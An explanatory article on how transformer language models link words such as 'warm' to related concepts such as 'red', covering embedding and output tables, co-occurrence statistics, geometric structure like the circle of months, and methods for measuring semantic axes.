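# How language models link words to related concepts, and how the prompt changes the link

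## What happens between a word in the prompt and the model's answer

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text called the prompt. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. They learn links between words and concepts from very large collections of text. For instance, given the prompt "The colour that goes with warm is", a model tends to continue with "red". A model's default association for a word is the concept it links to that word when the prompt gives no reason to choose another.

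Several parts of the program could hold such a link. Following the prompt from one end of a transformer to the other shows which.

### From words to vectors

The transformer receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined six models with vocabularies of about 49,000 to 262,000 tokens. The example prompt becomes roughly seven tokens, one per word. Spaces and capitals matter, so "warm" with a space before it, "warm" without one and "Warm" are usually three separate tokens. Before training, these tokens are no more related to each other than "warm" is to "spoon".

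The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, that serves as the token's starting point. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of Shravan's six models, the table has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers each, or about 927 million numbers. These numbers are part of the model's weights and stay fixed once training ends. As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, relations between rows therefore do not depend on the input text. For example, "warm" starts from the same row in a poem, a weather report and a paint catalogue.

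### Dot product and cosine similarity

Training tends to give related words similar rows, largely because they appear in similar text. Measuring that similarity takes two calculations that recur at nearly every later step.

Take three invented vectors with only two numbers each: warm = (3, 4), red = (4, 3) and blue = (−4, 3). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For warm and red it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. For warm and blue it is 3×(−4) + 4×3 = 0. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

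cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

All three invented vectors have length 5, so warm and red have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while warm and blue have a similarity of 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, when two vectors point in opposite directions, through 0, when they are perpendicular, to 1, when they point the same way.

Doubling red to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with warm to 48 but leaves their cosine similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A transformer scores its possible answers with the dot product, so the lengths of the vectors can also affect the scores.

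Words with opposite meanings can also lie close together, so one should not expect their cosine to be −1. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists "West" and "South" among the nearest rows to "East" in a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Like these directions, "warm" and "cold" fit into many of the same sentences, so they are probably neighbours too.

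### What the layers do

The seven rows now enter a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts.

The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the other position gets. The layer rescales the weights to sum to 1, then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The blog post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes this as two jobs: finding the positions that hold relevant information and transforming that information into something useful for predicting the next token.

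The other part is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it:

after attention = old vector + attention output

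after the layer = after attention + feed-forward output

From the first layer on, the vector at "warm" is a contextual vector, which mixes the word's row of the embedding table with information from other parts of the prompt. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "warm" can take in "colour" but not "is". The answer comes from the vector at "is", the last token, which is the only one that can draw on the entire prompt.

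### From the last vector to a word

When the layers are done, the model compares the final vector at "is" with every row of a second matrix, the output table (also called the unembedding). This table too has one row per token. The dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, give it in this form, where s is a token's score and τ is a setting called the temperature:

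p(token) = exp(s / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all tokens)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vocabulary contains only four colours, with scores of 5 for red, 4 for orange, 3 for yellow and 1 for blue. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises red's probability to 0.87, and raising it to 2 lowers red's probability to 0.47. The order of the colours stays the same at every temperature. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores.

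The software that runs the model can always pick the most probable token or sample at random according to the probabilities. When sampled at a temperature of 1, this invented model gives a colour other than red about one time in three, even though red is clearly its default association.

### One table or two

Some models use a single matrix as both embedding table and output table. Engineers call these models tied, and those with two separate matrices untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-2 and Google's Gemma as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied.

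In an untied model, the two tables differ a great deal. Lopardo and colleagues took an untied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and compared each token's row in one table with its row in the other. The average cosine similarity was 0.012, so the rows were almost perpendicular. Some of this difference could come from the tables using different coordinates, so they also looked for the rotation that best aligned the tables, which raised the similarity to 0.44. The best linear map of any kind raised it to 0.57, which is still only a moderate match. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also finds that the two sets of rows are largely perpendicular in several untied models.

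Anyone who looks up "warm" and "red" in a model therefore needs to know which table they are using. Two tokens with nearly the same row in the output table get nearly the same score from any final vector, so they compete for the same places in a sentence. This makes them alternatives to each other, but it doesn't mean that one answers a question about the other. A tied table also behaves more like an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo-1B with the untied version and found that the tied table matched the untied model's output table better than its embedding table (0.72 against 0.53 after the best linear map). They trace this to early training, when corrections from the output side are much larger.

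### Three meanings of "the model links warm to red"

The statement that a model links "warm" to "red" can mean any of the following:

- The rows for "warm" and "red" have a high cosine similarity in the embedding table.
- The contextual vectors of the two words have a high cosine similarity in some later layer.
- "Red" gets a high probability as the answer to a prompt about "warm".

Two words are equally close in the embedding table whatever the prompt, but their closeness in a later layer and the probability of the answer change with the prompt's wording.

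The model does more than find "warm" in the table and return the nearest colour or the nearest word. The nearest word would often be "Warm". Shravan looked up the five nearest rows for 20 probe words in each of his six models. Nearly half of the neighbours were the same word with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation. In the two word families where the measure was cleanest, the share was about two thirds. For "run" in DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five neighbours were variants of this kind, and neither "running" nor "runner" was among them.

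A nearest-neighbour lookup would also return the same word whatever the question was. In a 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small". They found separate groups of internal features (patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept) for the operation, "opposite", and for the word it applies to. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model produced the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, it produced a synonym of "small". The synonym swap worked only at about six times the natural strength, and part of the computation ran through attention, which their method could not trace. Even so, the results are hard to explain as a lookup. In the colour prompt, "the colour that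 goes with" is presumably the operation, though the experiment did not cover colours.

"Red" can be the answer even if its vector is not especially close to that of "warm", and Ravfogel and colleagues offer one mechanism. They trained small transformers on made-up facts in which each subject had several relations, as a person has a birthplace and an occupation. The subject's vector came to hold approximately the sum of its answers, one for each relation, and the feed-forward network learned to select the answer that matched the relation in the prompt. When they froze that network and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it retrieved new facts without retraining. If a vector is the sum of 16 perpendicular parts of equal length, its cosine similarity with any one of them is only 1/√16, or 0.25. "Red" could therefore be one of many parts of "warm", and the network could retrieve it even though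 the two vectors are not close.

These were toy models, but work on full-sized ones suggests something similar. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that for some relations a single linear map takes the subject's vector approximately to the answer. Such a map can link vectors that are far apart. For many other relations, the models answered correctly but no linear map captured how they did so.

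Words that are close in the embedding table don't necessarily stay close after passing through the layers, either. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters that Shravan trained, the nearest rows to "nation" included "world", "population" and "regime". After two layers, its neighbours were tokens such as "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". He cautions that larger models may behave differently.

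Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how well contextual vectors agree with answers in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 5,000 common English nouns, they had each model pick the two most related words from 16 candidates and, in a separate task, produce five associations of its own. They counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if they drew similar answers, then checked whether the same pairs had similar contextual vectors. Averaged over models, layers and prompts, the correlation was 0.43 for the multiple-choice task and 0.18 for free association. The lower figure partly reflects a noisier measurement, since free answers come from an open vocabulary and rarely overlap. But even with a correlation of 0.43, many pairs of words could have similar vectors and draw different answers, or the reverse.

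The embedding table still matters, because every computation on "warm" starts from its row. Kozlowski and colleagues edited rows in Gemma 3 models to move a word along a semantic axis, a direction from one opposite to another, such as from ugly to beautiful. The edits changed the models' answers. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind rather than cruel.

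### One row, several senses

"Warm" can describe a temperature, a friendly person or a class of colours, and the embedding table has one row for all three. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what to expect in such cases. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that a word's vector approaches a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. The weights are the shares of the word's occurrences that use each sense. If 70% of the uses of "warm" were about temperature, 20% about friendliness and 10% about colour (invented figures), then

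warm ≈ 0.7 × warm(temperature) + 0.2 × warm(friendliness) + 0.1 × warm(colour)

Researchers tested the idea by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones and comparing the resulting vectors with the predicted mixtures. For GloVe, a method that learns one vector per word, the cosine similarity was 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand. The proof covers older methods like GloVe, but not the embedding tables of transformers. A transformer's table also has only one row per token, though, so a mixture of some kind is a reasonable guess.

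The default association of "warm" is then also a mixture. "Red" might come from the temperature sense, through fire and glowing metal, or equally from the painter's sense, in which red, orange and yellow are all warm colours. Changing the prompt should affect the two routes differently. Mentioning paint should make orange and yellow more likely along with red, while mentioning a furnace should mainly make red more likely. We can't tell the two routes apart from the probability of "red" in a single prompt.

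## Why training places related words close together

Both of a transformer's tables start as random numbers. If the rows for two words end up close, training moved them there, mostly because of which words appear near which others in the text. Linguists described this link between a word's meaning and its neighbors decades before language models existed. The mathematics is clearest in word-embedding models, older programs such as word2vec that learn one fixed vector per word and have no layers. Transformers learn differently but end up with a similar arrangement.

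### The company a word keeps

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. It goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that we know a word by the company it keeps. For instance, "tepid" and "lukewarm" both appear near "water", "bath" and "tea", so someone who knew neither word could guess that they mean nearly the same thing.

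Words can also be linked because they appear together, as "warm" and "bath" do, even though they aren't interchangeable. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018) call this relatedness in *What the Vec?* and reserve "similarity" for words that appear near the same other words. "Warm" and "red" could be linked in either way. Writers might often use them in the same sentence, or they might use each word near "fire" and "sunset" but never use the two together.

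### Counting above chance

Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of how strongly two words are linked. "The" appears near "warm" far more often than "fire" does, because "the" appears near everything. A better measure is the ratio y, which is the number of times two words occur together divided by the number expected by chance. If "warm" and "fire" occur together 30 times and 20 would be expected by chance, y is 1.5.

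The logarithm of y is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced as a measure of word association in 1990:

PMI(warm, fire) = log( P(warm, fire) / (P(warm) × P(fire)) )

Here P(warm, fire) is the share of neighbouring word pairs that consist of these two words, and P(warm) and P(fire) are the shares of each word on its own. PMI is positive if each word makes the other more likely, zero if the words occur independently, and negative if each makes the other less likely. In the example, the PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41.

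Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, produces word vectors without calculating PMI. It gives each word two vectors, a word vector for when the word is the one under study and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. The program is trained to distinguish real pairs of neighbours in the text from random pairs, with k random pairs for every real one. It uses only the dot product x of the first word's word vector and the second word's context vector, which it converts into a probability that the pair is real with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x).

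In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training leads. Suppose a pair turns up R times in the real text, and chance predicts E times. The program then sees about R real copies and k × E random ones, so the best estimate of the probability that a copy is real is R/(R + kE). Setting the formula equal to this estimate gives e^x = R/(kE), and therefore

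word vector · context vector = log(R/E) − log k = PMI − log k

With one random pair for each real pair, the best probability for "warm" and "fire" is 30/50 = 0.6, and the dot product is 0.41, which equals their PMI. Word2vec thus compresses a large table of PMI values into short vectors without building the table.

The result holds exactly only if the vectors have enough numbers for each dot product to vary independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using five random word pairs for each real pair. The model missed the best possible value of its training objective by 39% with 100 numbers per vector and by 7% with 1,000.

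The equation links a word vector to a context vector, whereas people usually compare two word vectors. Levy and Goldberg found it intuitive that words with similar contexts should get similar word vectors, but they knew of no formal proof. Allen and colleagues supplied much of the missing argument. They took each word's full row of PMI values, one for every context word, and subtracted one row from another. For "warm" and "cold", the entry for a context word c becomes

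log( P(c | warm) / P(c | cold) )

where P(c | warm) is the probability of finding c near "warm". If the two words keep exactly the same company, every entry is zero and the rows are identical. Compressing the rows into shorter vectors by a linear map preserves such differences, so words with similar rows get similar vectors.

### An example with four words

PMI has one awkward property. If two words never occur together, y is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a better-behaved quantity, the difference between observed and expected co-occurrence divided by the average of the two. In terms of y, this is

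M = 2(y − 1)/(y + 1)

M lies between −2 and 2 and stays close to PMI unless y is extreme. For example, at y = 1.5, M is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41.

Suppose a small collection of text yields these counts, all of them invented:

| | fire | ice | weather | paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| cold | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| red | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| blue | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Each row adds up to 100 and the whole table to 400. The "fire" column adds up to 80, so chance predicts 100 × 80/400 = 20 occurrences of "warm" with "fire". The real count is 30, which makes y 1.5 and M 0.40. The same calculation for every cell gives the following values of M:

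| | fire | ice | weather | paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.40 | −0.67 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| cold | −0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| red | 0.40 | −0.67 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| blue | −0.67 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Each row can now serve as the word's vector. The nearest word to "warm" is its opposite, "cold", with a cosine similarity of 0.39. "Warm" is closer to "red" (−0.21) than to "blue" (−0.83), although the table contains no count of "warm" with "red".

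Splitting each dot product into two parts explains both results:

| Pair | From fire and ice | From weather and paint | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, cold | −0.53 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| warm, red | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| warm, blue | −0.53 | −1.00 | −1.53 | −0.83 |

"Red" and "blue" have the same entries for weather and paint. They differ only in their entries for fire and ice, where "red" matches "warm" exactly and "blue" has the reverse pattern. The link between "warm" and "red" comes entirely from words that appear with both.

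"Cold" ranks closest to "warm" because the two words are used similarly with "weather" and "paint", which outweighs their different use with "fire" and "ice". Most opposites follow this pattern. A drink, a front, a bath or a welcome can be warm or cold, and people talk about both in the same kinds of sentence. The two words differ in one respect and match in nearly all others, and cosine similarity adds up all of them. When a prompt asks for a colour, "cold" no longer fits, and "red" ranks ahead of "blue".

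The ranking also depends on the mix of text. If we drop the weather and paint columns, the cosine of "warm" with "red" rises to 1 and its cosine with "cold" falls to −0.88. A model trained mostly on texts about fires and glaciers might therefore place "warm" much closer to "red" than one trained on weather reports would.

### The strongest patterns come first

A real table of this kind has tens of thousands of rows and columns, and the vectors have only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers each. They can't hold everything in M. Karkada and colleagues build on a proof that models like word2vec keep its largest eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern that gives every word a score, together with a strength called the eigenvalue. Adding up all the patterns, each multiplied by its strength, gives back the matrix:

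M(i, j) = sum over modes of strength × score(i) × score(j)

A word's vector contains one number for each mode the model keeps. That number is the word's score on the mode multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of the mode's strength.

The four-word table shows what such modes look like. Since its rows and columns stand for different words, its modes are strictly speaking singular modes, the equivalent for tables of this type. It has three:

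- The strongest, with a strength of 2.12, gives "warm" and "cold" one sign and "red" and "blue" the other. It separates temperatures from colours.
- The next, with a strength of 1.51, gives "warm" and "red" one sign and "cold" and "blue" the other.
- The weakest, with a strength of 0.80, gives all four words the same score.

If a model could store only one number per word, "warm" and "cold" would be identical. The model would need a second number to tell them apart and to represent anything "warm" has in common with "red". This second pattern is also a simple semantic axis from cold to warm. The square-root scaling changes the cosines of "warm" to 0.32 with "cold", 0.04 with "red" and −0.64 with "blue", but not their order.

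Broad distinctions tend to be strongest in real text too. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and that the average value of M falls roughly exponentially with distance. They proved that, in an idealised version of this pattern, the leading modes separate the broadest categories first and then finer and finer ones. In a small set of words for living things, one mode separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

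The same order appeared in the output table of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. Gemma uses the same table for its input embeddings, so the finding applies to those as well. The experiment did not cover "warm" and "cold" because they are mostly adjectives, but the pattern would explain why opposites are neighbours. They belong to the same broad categories and differ only in a late, weak mode.

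### Why predicting the next word has a similar effect

A transformer learns by predicting the next token of a text, rather than by sorting real pairs from random ones. Training adjusts the model's numbers according to the token that actually follows. In the output table, it moves the correct token's row towards the final vector, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It moves every other token's row away from the final vector, in proportion to that token's probability.

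After "The bath water was still", the next word is sometimes "warm" and sometimes "cold". Over millions of such sentences, training pulls the rows for both words towards many of the same final vectors. The rows need to differ only so that the model can predict the right word when the earlier text indicates the temperature.

The softmax formula allows a more exact statement. At a temperature setting of 1,

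(row for "warm" − row for "cold") · final vector = log( p(warm) / p(cold) )

If the two words were equally probable after every prompt, their scores would always be equal. If the final vectors also pointed in enough different directions, the two words' rows would have to be identical. If "cold" is 20 times as probable as "warm" after a prompt about a frozen lake (an invented figure), their rows must differ enough to produce a gap of log 20, or about 3, between their scores. Words that fit the same contexts therefore need similar rows, and the differences between their rows reflect the contexts that favour one over the other.

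In the output table, "warm" probably lies closer to "cold" than to "red". Either "warm" or "red" would fit in some sentences, such as one about glowing embers, but either "warm" or "cold" would fit in many more.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed this process for an idealised model. They started from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell records only whether the word ever follows the context, not how often. Next-word training leads the model's vectors to encode the strongest patterns in this table, although the model never builds the table itself. In artificial sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Models also learned stronger patterns earlier in training. A two-layer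 transformer could tell the broad categories apart after 20 passes through the data, but learned finer ones, such as living in water, only between passes 40 and 200.

The idealised model differs from real ones in three important ways. Its vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, whereas those of real models have far fewer. Training can adjust the vector for each context directly, while a real model has to compute that vector through a stack of layers. The proof about the order of learning also uses a simpler training objective than the usual one. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis found readable groups of words in GPT-2's output table, so the approach is not confined to toy data.

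The embedding table is harder to analyse because its corrections pass back through all the layers. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) followed its rows through training in models that start with very small random numbers. At first, a token's row mainly reflects which tokens tend to appear after it, whether immediately or further on. Later, the row for "warm" also reflects combinations, such as which tokens tend to come next when both "warm" and "paint" have appeared.

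Yao and colleagues attribute this order to the small numbers that training starts from. Each additional word multiplies a combination's influence by another small number, so combinations have little effect until the numbers have grown. In a model that learned addition, the rows for numbers first lined up by size, and odd and even numbers separated only later. Even the simplest statistics contain a good deal of meaning, though. When Yao and colleagues calculated them from ordinary text, weekdays formed a cycle and related nouns formed groups.

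The output table thus depends on the text before a word, while the embedding table, at least early on, depends on the text after it. This may partly explain why the two tables of an untied model differ so much.

### Months form a circle, even when they never meet

In the four-word example, "warm" and "red" were linked even though they were never counted together. Karkada and colleagues used the months of the year to test whether such indirect links also work at scale. They counted how often any two of the 25,000 most frequent words appeared at most 16 words apart in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, giving closer pairs more weight.

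How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. January and February occur together about as often as November and December, for example. In the matrix M, each month's row is then roughly the previous month's row shifted by one place. The modes of such a matrix are waves that run around the calendar. If we number the months m from 0 to 11, the two strongest modes give month m the scores

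cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, with 30 degrees between one month and the next. In this plane, neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87, months a quarter of a year apart have 0, and January and July have −1. Weaker modes complete two or more waves per year, which bends the circle into a shape like a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in word vectors from Wikipedia. They also found it inside the language model Gemma 2 2B when they gave it the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by the name of a month.

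They then removed the direct evidence of how the months are related by replacing the observed co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance. This sets M to zero for each pair, so the matrix no longer linked January more closely to February than to August. When they computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane, because its other meaning distorts its vector.) The dot products between the new vectors were even close to the co-occurrences they had removed.

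The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. December and January occur with similar seasonal words, so their vectors end up close. To check this, Karkada and colleagues built a tiny matrix from the 12 months and just 10 seasonal words, again leaving out how often the months occur with each other. This was enough to recover the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months came out in the wrong order, as expected.

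The link survives because it depends on many words. Removing the pairs of months changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million cells. The strength of the seasonal modes grows with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, so changing a few cells hardly affects them. Short vectors also help because they keep only the strongest modes, which have to fit words such as "skiing" and "beach" as well as the months. In the idealised case where each vector had as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, the dot products would reproduce the matrix, including the zeros for the removed pairs.

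This suggests that associations are hard to weaken. By the same logic, deleting every sentence that contains both "warm" and "red" from the training text would probably leave much of the link intact, since fire, embers and sunsets would still connect them. One would have to change which other words they appear with. However, Karkada and colleagues tested months, not colours, and time of year may affect more words than the warmth of a colour does.

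### Chords, stars and hues

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof for the circle of months to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging the words in a family that leaves their co-occurrences unchanged, such as replacing each month with the next. The theory predicts the embedding's possible shapes from the symmetry, and the text determines how strongly each shape appears.

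The first new case was music, with chords in place of words. In Bach's 371 chorales, the co-occurrence of two chords stays about the same if one moves both up or down the scale by the same amount, or turns both upside down in a way that exchanges major and minor. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions of the 24 chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the vectors computed from the chorales.

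The other new case was the night sky, where the vectors for star names should form a sphere if how often two names co-occur depends only on the angle between the stars. Storan and colleagues examined vectors for 188 stars and constellations from Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. When they rotated the vectors to fit the true positions in the sky as closely as possible, the average cosine between the two was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the names. Four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, gave a weaker match to the sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names.

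By contrast, 17 million words of Wikipedia did not show this pattern, because the words there mostly had meanings unrelated to the sky. A small amount of relevant text can therefore contain a pattern that a much larger general collection lacks. Books on painting might contribute more to the link between "warm" and "red" than their share of the training text would suggest.

Colours also form a ring. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took colour names from a public survey, leaving out dull and very bright shades and names such as those of fruits and gemstones. They put each name into the sentence "The color of the object is…", followed by a question about the object's colour, and passed the result to one of OpenAI's text embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. When they reduced the vectors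 from 3,072 numbers to the three directions with the most variation, the colours formed a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

The colours follow the order of the colour wheel. Arranging them by wavelength would put red and violet at opposite ends. The distances between colours matched the wheel less well than their order did. Modell and colleagues considered the match in distances only "weakly plausible", whereas for dates of the year, distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distances in the calendar.

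The colours that painters call warm (red, orange and yellow) are next to one another on this loop, so a link from "warm" to one of them could easily extend to the others. But the experiment did not include the word "warm", so it can't show which part of the loop is closest to that word.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs about M apply to word-embedding models, and no theorem yet shows that the vectors inside a large language model must follow the same rule. Karkada and colleagues derive their results for word-embedding algorithms and then check them against language models. Storan and colleagues call the step to language models an empirical premise. The evidence for it is good for the cases described here, which are months in Gemma 2 2B, categories of nouns in Gemma 2B and stars in Mistral Large 2. But researchers chose months, chords and stars because their co-occurrences have an unusually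 neat symmetry, and Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to have no such symmetry.

A word's vector can reflect how the tokenizer splits the word as well as what it means, which creates patterns unrelated to co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single digits, gave similar vectors to years that end in the same digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. In the same model, the strongest pattern among the names of US states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from single-token names.

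The theory has a further gap for colours. Karkada and colleagues mention colour and temperature among the concepts that form regular shapes inside language models, but only assume that simple text statistics produce those shapes too. Modell and colleagues found the ring of hues without counting how often colour names occur together. Co-occurrence is a plausible explanation for a default association between "warm" and "red", but real counts for the two words could differ from the invented ones.

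## How to measure an association in the embedding table and test whether it matters

Anyone can download the tables of an open model and compute the cosine similarity of "warm" and "red". The result is hard to interpret because, as the four-word example showed, cosine combines every respect in which two words match or differ. A semantic axis isolates one respect, such as temperature, so researchers can compare a word's position on it with people's ratings of the word. However, finding an association in the table doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change a word's row and check whether the model's answers change.

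### Choosing the table and the words

The embedding table is the relevant matrix for a word in the prompt. The output table is better for questions about competing answers, such as whether a model that is likely to output "red" is also likely to output "crimson".

A word has its own row in the embedding table only if it is a single token. If a tokenizer splits "lukewarm" into "luke" and "warm", neither row represents the whole word, and averaging them mixes a man's name with a temperature. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 of their 360 words for this reason. The word's form should also match the one in the prompt, usually lower case with a space in front.

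The cosine of "warm" and "red" can be compared with those of "warm" and the other colour words, and of "warm" and a few hundred unrelated words. This is safer than comparing it with the cosine of two random directions, because the rows of a real table aren't random and may all point partly in the same direction. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of about 1/√n, according to the blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. With 2,048 numbers per vector, the deviation is about 0.02. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be far from chance for random directions, but if the rows do share a direction, even unrelated words could have a cosine that high.

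### Building a semantic axis

An axis from cold to warm starts with pairs of opposites, such as warm and cold, hot and icy, or heated and chilled. Kozlowski and colleagues use ten pairs per axis. For each pair, they subtract one word's row from the other's and divide the result by its length, so that every pair counts equally. The axis is the average:

axis = average over pairs of (warm word − cold word) / ‖warm word − cold word‖

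A word's score is its cosine similarity with the axis.

In the four-word example, "warm" minus "cold" is (1.07, −1.07, 0, 0). The two words have the same entries for weather and paint, so these cancel, leaving only fire and ice. On this axis, "red" and "warm" both score +0.55, and "blue" scores −0.55. "Red" and "warm" are therefore equally warm by this measure, although the ordinary cosine between them is −0.21.

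In a real table, relying on a single pair would be risky because its words can differ in more than temperature. "Cold", unlike "warm", is also an illness. As an invented example, suppose that each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.5 with the true temperature direction, and that the rest of each difference is unrelated to the other pairs. Building the axis from ten pairs instead of one then raises its cosine with the true direction from 0.5 to 0.88.

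Averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the warm word is the more common one in most pairs, the axis will partly measure how common a word is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) reports a direction for how common a word is in the output table of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, found by comparing common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible". The warm word should therefore be the more common one in some pairs and the rarer one in others. No pair should contain a colour, because that would partly build in the score of "red".

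Park and colleagues also used a check that works for any axis. For each of 27 concepts, such as male to female, they computed the direction from all the word pairs except one and measured how well the remaining pair lined up with it. The left-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the step from a thing to one of its parts. The step from a thing to its colour passed, but any step from a noun to a colour word might go in a similar direction, so this isn't evidence that the model links each thing to the right colour. If a pair on a temperature axis doesn't line up with the other nine, it probably doesn't belong.

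### How well the scores agree with people

Psychologists have collected suitable ratings since the 1950s using the semantic differential, a method in which people rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Kozlowski and colleagues used a recent survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. After removing unsuitable items, they had 301 words and 28 scales. They then scored the same words on 28 axes in the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

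The correlation between the scores and the ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. At 0.7, the scores account for about half of the variation in the ratings, and at 0.3, about a tenth. An axis can therefore rank many words in roughly the order people would, but the score of any one word may be far off. Agreement was moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

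The scales also relate to each other much as they do in the survey, where, for example, people tend to rate soft things as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of scales, once from the ratings and once from the scores in Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.82. The cosines between the axes themselves, which don't depend on the choice of the 301 words, matched the survey nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.76. Many pairs of axes were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

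Because the scales overlap, a few dimensions capture much of what all 28 measure. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for these dimensions with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the scores vary most. The first three accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In the survey, the three dimensions were roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive, as in earlier psychological research. In the Gemma models, the first was also good–bad. The second was closer to vividness, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" and "slow" at the other, and the third was roughly activity.

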